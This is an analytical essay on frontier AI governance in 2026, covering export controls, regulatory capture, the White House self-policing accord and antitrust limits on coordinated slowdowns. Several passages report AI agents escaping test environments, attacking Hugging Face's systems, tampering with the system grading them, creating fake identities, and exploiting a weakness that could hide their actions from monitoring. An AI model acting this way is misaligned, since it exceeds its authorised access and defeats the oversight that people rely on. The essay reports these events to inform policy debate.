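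People use AI to write, do research and run businesses, so an official who can block access to a model can interfere with all three, and officials sometimes act from spite or political interest. How much power they get depends on the rule. An official who can refuse a licence can punish a developer for its politics, but one who only receives incident reports has much less power to do so. Company executives can have similar motives, and a few of them decide which subjects a popular model will refuse to discuss. Users can avoid those limits only if they can switch to another model.

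Montana turned this concern into law with its Right to Compute Act of 2025, and legislators in other states have proposed similar bills. Under the act, the state may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. American courts apply a similar test to many laws that restrict speech, and few laws pass it. Yet the act itself imposes one binding rule on AI, requiring a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls. The act can't bind Congress or other states.

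Free-speech objections may apply even to laws that only require disclosure. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licensing scheme for it was unconstitutional, though the court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. It is harder to argue that model weights are speech, because no programmer writes or reads them. In the Character.AI lawsuit, the Florida judge said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

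In 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably forced the companies to state opinions on contested subjects. An AI developer could make the same argument against a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California can answer that a safety plan describes how a company makes its product, and courts give states more room to require companies to disclose facts of that kind.

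### Eighteen days in June 2026

The Trump administration has given people who distrust officials plenty of evidence. Ramos recounts in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* that the Defence Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company insisted on safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Officials generally reserve the label for companies with links to foreign adversaries, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts, and one judge paused the designation, but an appeals court refused to.

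On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market within hours. Its licence requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

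Anthropic thought officials had misunderstood a possible jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and sent staff to Washington to argue its case. The Commerce Department had acted after warnings from Amazon and other companies, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops competing models. Whatever its motive, Amazon helped to take Anthropic's models off the market without having to make its case in public.

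When Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, he wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", which the company could reasonably have said it was already doing. He also wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Other developers cannot learn from either phrase how to avoid the same order. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

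The same month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Executives at frontier companies told Politico that this improvised oversight was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Their industry had donated heavily to Trump, expecting him to leave AI alone. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but it didn't let officials choose who could use a model.

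### Does having no statute restrain officials?

The June order complicates Milei's argument because Congress had passed no frontier AI law for officials to abuse. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. The act also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions. A frontier AI law could have required a published standard, written reasons and a right of appeal, which would have left officials less freedom than Lutnick had.

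Opponents can fairly reply that a new statute wouldn't remove the old powers unless Congress said so, and that a government with both an AI regulator and export controls could use whichever was more convenient. The June restrictions also ended after 18 days, whereas a licensing agency would review every major model for as long as the agency existed. Defeating a disclosure bill in Utah doesn't protect developers from arbitrary federal orders. To do that, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to keep a model off the market, or limit the export law directly.

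### How companies capture their regulators

The fear of large developers draws on the theory of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A company may gain a great deal from a favourable rule while each of its customers loses only a little, so the company has more reason to lobby. Stigler thought industries especially wanted the state to keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes for their products. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

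In frontier AI, capture would work like this:

1. Compliance has a fixed cost. Suppose testing, audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year whatever the company's size. That is about 0.02 per cent of sales for a developer that sells $47 billion a year, and 20 per cent for a start-up that sells $50 million.
2. The regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and the leading developers employ most of them. It ends up borrowing their staff, their tests and their idea of what a safe company looks like.
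3. If the law requires a licence, a newcomer must also pay for the wait. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and waits six months needs another $60 million from investors before it can sell anything. An established developer can live on its older models.
4. The companies that already have licences then lobby to keep the system.

There is some evidence for the first step. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the GDPR. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators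 paid the most attention.

California's SB 53 gives large developers little of this protection. Its heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, so the same $10 million would be at most 2 per cent of a covered company's sales, and the law requires no licence. The argument is much stronger against the proposals that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November 2026. According to a hostile but fairly detailed summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he wants mandatory testing by the government or organisations it licenses, and wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as release.

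David Sacks, a venture investor and former White House AI adviser, calls an earlier version of this idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would queue for approval and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture". Sacks also objects to the people who would do the testing, saying in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

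The evaluator METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says part of METR's funding comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties don't show that METR has gone easy on Anthropic, but a regulator that relied on METR would need safeguards against bias, not just trust. Anthropic has proposed assigning evaluators to companies at random, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. That would stop a developer from picking a friendly evaluator, though it would help less if there are few evaluators and they share the same donors.

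Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down without asking for a law. Amodei has since said that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That delay is expensive if the only aim is to hurt competitors. But a sincere proposal can still shut out competitors, so Amodei's motives matter less than which companies could meet the requirements.

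Rules can also protect the public and large companies at the same time. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* recounts that the big Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to their meat. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay for inspection, and they won, while smaller packers took on new burdens. The newsletter presents the story as a warning about AI, but it leaves open whether inspection made people who ate the meat better off.

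### Cohere and "little tech"

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the larger companies of using fear to get competition rules relaxed and to dictate terms to everyone else in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026). He called the arrangement a cartel. His best precedent is credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies official status without publishing criteria for others who wanted it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 financial crisis.

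Congress required an open application process for credit rating agencies in 2006, and more agencies have qualified since, but the original three still issue the great majority of ratings. So a closed licensing scheme can entrench a few companies, and opening it later may not reverse that.

Gomez is not against rules, however. He writes that "AI needs guardrails" and that the dispute is over who writes them. He told an investment summit that solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He also has a commercial interest, because Cohere sells models that customers run on their own servers, and its chief AI officer reported a "huge number of inbounds" from companies and governments after the June restrictions.

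The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar case for start-ups, which it calls "little tech". Its founders argued in 2024 that big companies use government to block new competitors, and the firm wants laws to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate development. This is a reasonable objection to a licence that depends only on computation, since a start-up with wealthy backers might need one before it had any revenue, but a weak one to rules that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in sales. The firm has also invested in OpenAI, so it doesn't speak only for small companies.

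Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that audits are a fixed cost, whereas liability grows with the harm a product can do. The columnist, Erick Erickson, says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the piece, so its facts need checking, but the argument is sound. Anyone who opposes rules because they burden small companies should therefore prefer liability, and will find it much harder to explain why large developers should face less liability too.

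### Models that anyone can run

On Stigler's theory, established companies would like the state to suppress substitutes for their products, such as open-weight models. Mark Zuckerberg told the G20 meeting in September that countries should not restrict them. The Indian Express points out that he had been trying to make Meta a leader in open-weight models, so restrictions would hurt his plans.

Licensing rules could end open-weight models without explicitly banning them. A licence usually comes with continuing duties, such as watching for misuse or withdrawing a dangerous product. A developer that has published its model's weights can do neither, because it doesn't know who has copies and can't switch them off. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. After open-weight supporters complained, legislators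 limited this duty to copies the developer still controlled.

Supporters of open weights say the models protect people from both governments and large companies. In June, foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in one evening. Nobody could have cut them off from a model running on their own servers. Researchers can examine open weights directly, and a small company can build on them without paying a competitor or asking its permission.

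But users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with further training. How much this matters depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with the model but not with what is already available. A 2024 US government report found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but recommended monitoring for it.

The risk has probably grown since then. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too powerful to release broadly. If open-weight models are still four to eight months behind, anyone may soon be able to download a model with similar abilities. Defenders can reply that the delay gives companies time to fix their software, and that an American ban wouldn't stop Chinese developers from publishing their models. Still, once an open-weight model is released, no one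 can keep it from people who would misuse it. A preventive test is therefore more useful for these models than for any others, and also more likely to stop a release altogether.

### Which side the money is on

Most large developers at first opposed frontier AI laws, which counts against the claim that such laws protect them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz. After legislators made amendments it had asked for, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while Andreessen Horowitz and several technology trade groups fought it. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had joined a similar federal or European scheme.

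OpenAI later changed its position, and on 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four pending California bills, according to Malone News. People who suspect capture say companies resist rules until they seem inevitable and then try to write them. OpenAI's reversal fits that account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the Hugging Face break-in changed minds or made opposition embarrassing. If both support and opposition count as signs of capture, lobbying can't show whether capture is happening, and the better evidence is whom each bill exempts and what it requires of newcomers.

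The two main political funding networks were both paid for largely by technology money. They spent similar amounts on the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light-touch federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Marc Andreessen | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
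| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, lost his Democratic primary for Congress in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports from election filings that the two networks spent $21.3 million on that race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. The figure for his race is a little lower than the table implies. Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, since it backed many candidates in safe seats. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the new governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

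*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife had given Leading the Future $25 million, and that the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

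Public First's funding has a similar problem. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. So a leading developer is helping to fund the campaign for stricter rules, as the capture theory predicts. But the president of its largest rival has funded the campaign against those rules, which makes it hard to believe that big developers as a group expect to benefit from regulation.

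### Capture without a law

Large companies can shape voluntary schemes even more easily than mandatory rules, because they don't need legislators to agree. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority even receives reports under the White House accord. A company that might have had to lobby a regulator for an easy test can instead agree on one with its competitors.

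A voluntary scheme is less useful than a mandatory one for shutting out rivals. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to release models more slowly, Meta could ignore them and take their customers. Agreements among competitors tend to break down for this reason, and can also be illegal. Because of antitrust law, Amodei has asked for the government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least enable them, which is why Sacks and Gomez both talk about a cartel.

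The protection disappears if other institutions rely on the scheme. Government buyers might accept only models that had passed the accord's audits, or insurers might refuse to cover firms whose models had not. A start-up would then have to meet a standard that its largest competitors wrote, without the public consultation or right of appeal that a regulator would normally have to offer.

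## The argument that companies can govern themselves

The White House accord leaves the safety of frontier AI to the companies that build it. On the day he signed it, President Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The argument for trusting the companies runs like this:

1. Developers know their own systems far better than any official does.
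2. Carelessness is expensive, because customers leave, insurers charge more and victims sue.
3. Companies can rewrite a voluntary standard in weeks, while a legislature may need years to change a law.
4. So developers will control the dangers at least as well as a regulator would, and at lower cost.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since a regulator would have to learn about a new model from the people who trained it. But a company that knows about a danger may still have no reason to spend money on preventing it, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise. Customers do stop using products that fail them. A bank, for example, will drop a model that leaks its clients' records. But it has much less reason to leave a developer whose test agents broke into someone else's servers, because the bank lost nothing.

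### Safety frameworks and outside evaluators

A safety framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions its developer will take if a model has them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too.

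The company itself decides which level a model has reached. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, an expert told Fortune that on a plain reading OpenAI's models had crossed the Critical threshold for hacking, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. But the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that this vague wording is open to dispute. OpenAI didn't say whether the models had crossed the threshold. About two weeks later it determined that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

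Outside evaluators can check a company's judgment if the company gives them access. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The review found problems that OpenAI had missed, which is a good argument for using evaluators, but a weaker one for relying on them alone, since they couldn't order repairs.

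Anthropic has promised to give evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The arrangement is modeled on banking, where federal supervisors work inside the largest banks, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. Bank supervisors can also order a bank to change what it does, and the bank can't make them leave.

Under Google's more modest proposal, established audit firms would visit yearly and at first focus on whether a company had followed its own stated process, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, so a company with a weak process could pass easily. Meta's main policy statement doesn't mention external audits, but Meta has since agreed to one by signing the accord.

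### The accord of 29 September 2026

Six executives signed the accord with Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The one-page text adds some detail to the four layers, which are internal controls, internal checks, outside audit and board oversight. Under the accord, the controls should cover areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats during both training and deployment. They should also stop models from entering outside systems in unintended ways. The board committee should be independent and make sure the company fixes any problems the internal team and the auditor find.

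This resembles how large companies check their accounts, and it covers training, which most American law doesn't. But financial auditing works as well as it does partly because the law limits who can do it. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors.

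The accord has no equivalent rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, correctly points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could assess controls it had helped design, or agree to leave out the biggest risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its signatories committed to the controls whether or not a law requires them. AP found that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. Amodei was cautious at the White House and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

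The administration has since added deadlines. Officials from its AI task force met the companies on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, but they don't cover the auditor's first report.

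The companies made similar voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in July and September 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that after Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep those commitments, and only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which doesn't mean they had stopped honoring the commitments. An earlier review by MIT Technology Review found some progress on testing and cybersecurity but said public reporting needed more work.

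Schemes in other industries offer better evidence because they have run longer. American chemical companies adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. The economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no effective penalties at the time. American nuclear operators did better with an inspection body they set up after Three Mile Island. Its ratings affect what each operator pays for insurance, and a federal regulator can close a plant that ignores it. The accord has outside inspection but no penalties or regulator to back it up.

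### Agents outside their test environments

The accord's language about hacking came after several incidents in which models left their test environments. The largest was the Hugging Face break-in. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped, roughly 95 per cent of them running on an unreleased research model. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them.

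Anthropic has reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino. Meta has also disclosed a case. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

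These incidents weaken the first premise without refuting it. The developers had better access to their models than anyone, but they didn't predict what the agents would do and didn't always notice when they did it. A regulator might have known even less, but it could have required a test network with no route to the internet without understanding the model. OpenAI adopted that precaution after a second escape, in September.

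### The pauses of August and September

The companies' response is the best evidence for self-government. No court or agency ordered any of the following:

| Company | What it stopped or put off | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
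| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, as the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Delaying a finished product is expensive, and a company that cared only about its image could have released the model and withheld the test results.

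The August changes were also fast and detailed. Under the new procedure, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying action. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computation it monitors. Congress could hardly have written such a rule in a month, which supports the third premise.

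The pauses were limited, however. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls the August pause "narrower than the word implies", since other training continued. About a month after OpenAI announced its tighter controls, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences, which found more ways to escape and reach the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the faults and made its own decision to resume training after 11 days.

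The August pause may not have been purely voluntary either. California's SB 53 already made OpenAI's framework enforceable, so once the company had said that Astra might be Critical, training it without the required safeguards would have carried some legal risk. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

### Standards can also get weaker

A company can loosen a voluntary standard as quickly as it can tighten one. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic can argue that if a careful developer stops, less careful ones will lead the field. That may be true, but the pledge was supposed to matter most when keeping it would make the company fall behind.

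Voluntary standards can also fall behind the technology, as laws do. In August OpenAI described its own framework, written largely in December 2023 and updated in April 2025, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI could have revised it again at any time, but seems to have needed a serious incident first, as legislatures often do.

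### Slowing down alone

Anthropic's worry about its competitors is reasonable. Take two developers with the same number of chips, and suppose that half of one developer's work needs monitoring that adds 20 per cent to its cost. That developer needs

0.5 + (0.5 × 1.2) = 1.1

units of computation for every unit its rival needs. The rival can finish a year's work in 12/1.1 = 10.9 months, so it gains about a month each year by not monitoring. A two-week pause adds half as much again. The careful developer might earn some of this back by avoiding an expensive accident. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computation just to investigate the Hugging Face hack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But that is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and probably much less than a month's lead is worth.

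Senior employees of several leading developers describe the same pressure. In July 2026, they signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They wanted governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

Defenders can answer that OpenAI did slow down and is still at the frontier. Sam Altman said in August that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks and stay at the frontier, but nobody knows whether one would stop for a year if its safety work needed that long.

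### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

If all the leading developers slowed down together, none of them would lose ground to the others. Amodei called for something like this on 12 September, and the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

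Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds, including plain agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, even when the motive is good. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A promise by competitors to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like a limit on output. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks it would be legally safer for companies to fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable. Even under the rule of reason, the safety argument has a poor history. A society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, rejecting the argument that competition itself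 was dangerous.

The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This is a problem for anyone who wants the industry to restrain itself without new laws, because the companies may jointly ask for a rule that binds them all but might break the law by privately agreeing to do what it would require.

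Sharing information about dangers carries much less antitrust risk. Federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could exchange technical data about cyberattacks, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for sharing details of incidents and weaknesses. The agencies' statement may not cover talks about release dates or the pace of development. OpenAI said in September that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. A pending bill would give such exchanges a narrow antitrust exemption.

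*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that when companies request regulations and an exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off" (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). Friendlier guidance from the FTC wouldn't fully protect companies, because private plaintiffs could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses.

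The accord has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring think this may raise antitrust concerns. Trump's signature doesn't give them immunity. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that this was no defence without authority from Congress. After signing the accord, Trump set up a task force to help make it work. Ferguson helps lead it, though he also enforces the antitrust law that could limit the accord.

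### Publicity as a substitute for law

Defenders of self-government can argue that public exposure did what a regulator is supposed to do, and got results faster than most legislatures could have. Within about eleven weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had brought in outside investigators and paused training twice, Anthropic had searched its old test records, and six companies had agreed to external audits.

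The companies were not always the first to disclose incidents, though. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July covered tests going back to April. OpenAI knew for weeks about the breach of Australia's health data portal before it told the government.

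Companies can fairly reply that no law can make them report what they haven't noticed. That explains Anthropic's delay, but not OpenAI's in telling Australia. A fixed deadline, such as the 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act, is meant for cases where a company knows about an incident but hasn't told anyone. Which cases it covers depends on how each law defines an incident. The accord sets no such deadline, and its external auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which can decide how much to tell the public.

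## How opponents of rules answer the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe

The auditors who check the White House accord will report to the companies' own boards. That may be good enough if the worst that can happen is another Hugging Face break-in. Many supporters of binding rules expect far worse, and their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could do mass harm that nobody could reverse, either because people misuse it or because it escapes human control.
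2. Developers would bear only a small part of the cost.
3. Developers can't yet show that they can control their systems.
4. The state must therefore make them prove that a system is safe enough, or hold back until they can.

The fourth premise is really the conclusion, and it doesn't follow from the others alone. An opponent may accept the first three and still reject the rule, because a rule can fail to reduce a real danger.

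### Three warnings from 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thinks has sped up progress drastically since the summer. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2017 NotPetya attack, one of the costliest so far, caused about $10 billion in damage.

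Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. He writes that today's models are a "gold mine" for that research, and that an extra year or two of it would greatly reduce the risk.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, employees of frontier companies described the pressure not to slow down alone. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and some had doubts even about the tools. Danny Sawyer of Google thought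 deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote systems that are safe by design.

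None of the three statements goes as far as the fourth premise. Sam Altman came closer at the same meeting, when he said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe. But he described this as a duty of companies, whereas the advocates want the state to enforce it. Anthropic had gone further in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and proposed giving the government authority to block risky models.

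### A forecast about the median

The bluntest reply is that the danger is imaginary. Trump, for example, called it a hoax. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of this argument in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which calls superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their forecast of a normal technology describes the median outcome, and that they have not tried to quantify probabilities. An advocate of rules can accept that forecast, since someone who gives AI a 90 per cent chance of behaving like electricity and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster also expects a normal technology at the median. To answer that advocate, Narayanan and Kapoor need their separate arguments that nobody can estimate such a chance reliably and that restrictions could increase the danger.

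The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence for the third premise, because the agents attacked targets that nobody had given them. It is much weaker evidence for the first. Amodei himself says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. To get from this incident to a botnet across the whole internet, he assumes that abilities will keep growing while control does not improve.

His forecast at least gives dates, from March to September 2027. If what he predicted doesn't happen in that period, opponents will say he was wrong, and he can say that the precautions worked. Tests on an isolated network could help settle the matter sooner by measuring how long a swarm of agents can keep control of machines while defenders try to remove it.

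### Milei's arithmetic

Opponents often point out that people have feared new technologies before. Javier Milei told the UN General Assembly in September that fears of destruction, above all of jobs, had accompanied the printing press, the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Río Negro's *Carrera por la Inteligencia Artificial* reports a calculation he used to ridicule these fears. If employment had stayed constant since the Industrial Revolution while the population grew tenfold, he said, 90 per cent of the world would now be unemployed.

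The sum is right. The world had about 800 million people then and has a little over 8 billion now. If the same share of them want to work, the proportion without a job would be

1 − (800 million / 8 billion) = 0.9.

Unemployment is around 5 per cent, so the economy doesn't contain a fixed number of jobs for machines to use up. This is a good reply to people who assume that it does, but it doesn't fully answer those who fear that AI will do the new jobs as well. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because engines took over both the old hauling and the new hauling that a growing economy needed.

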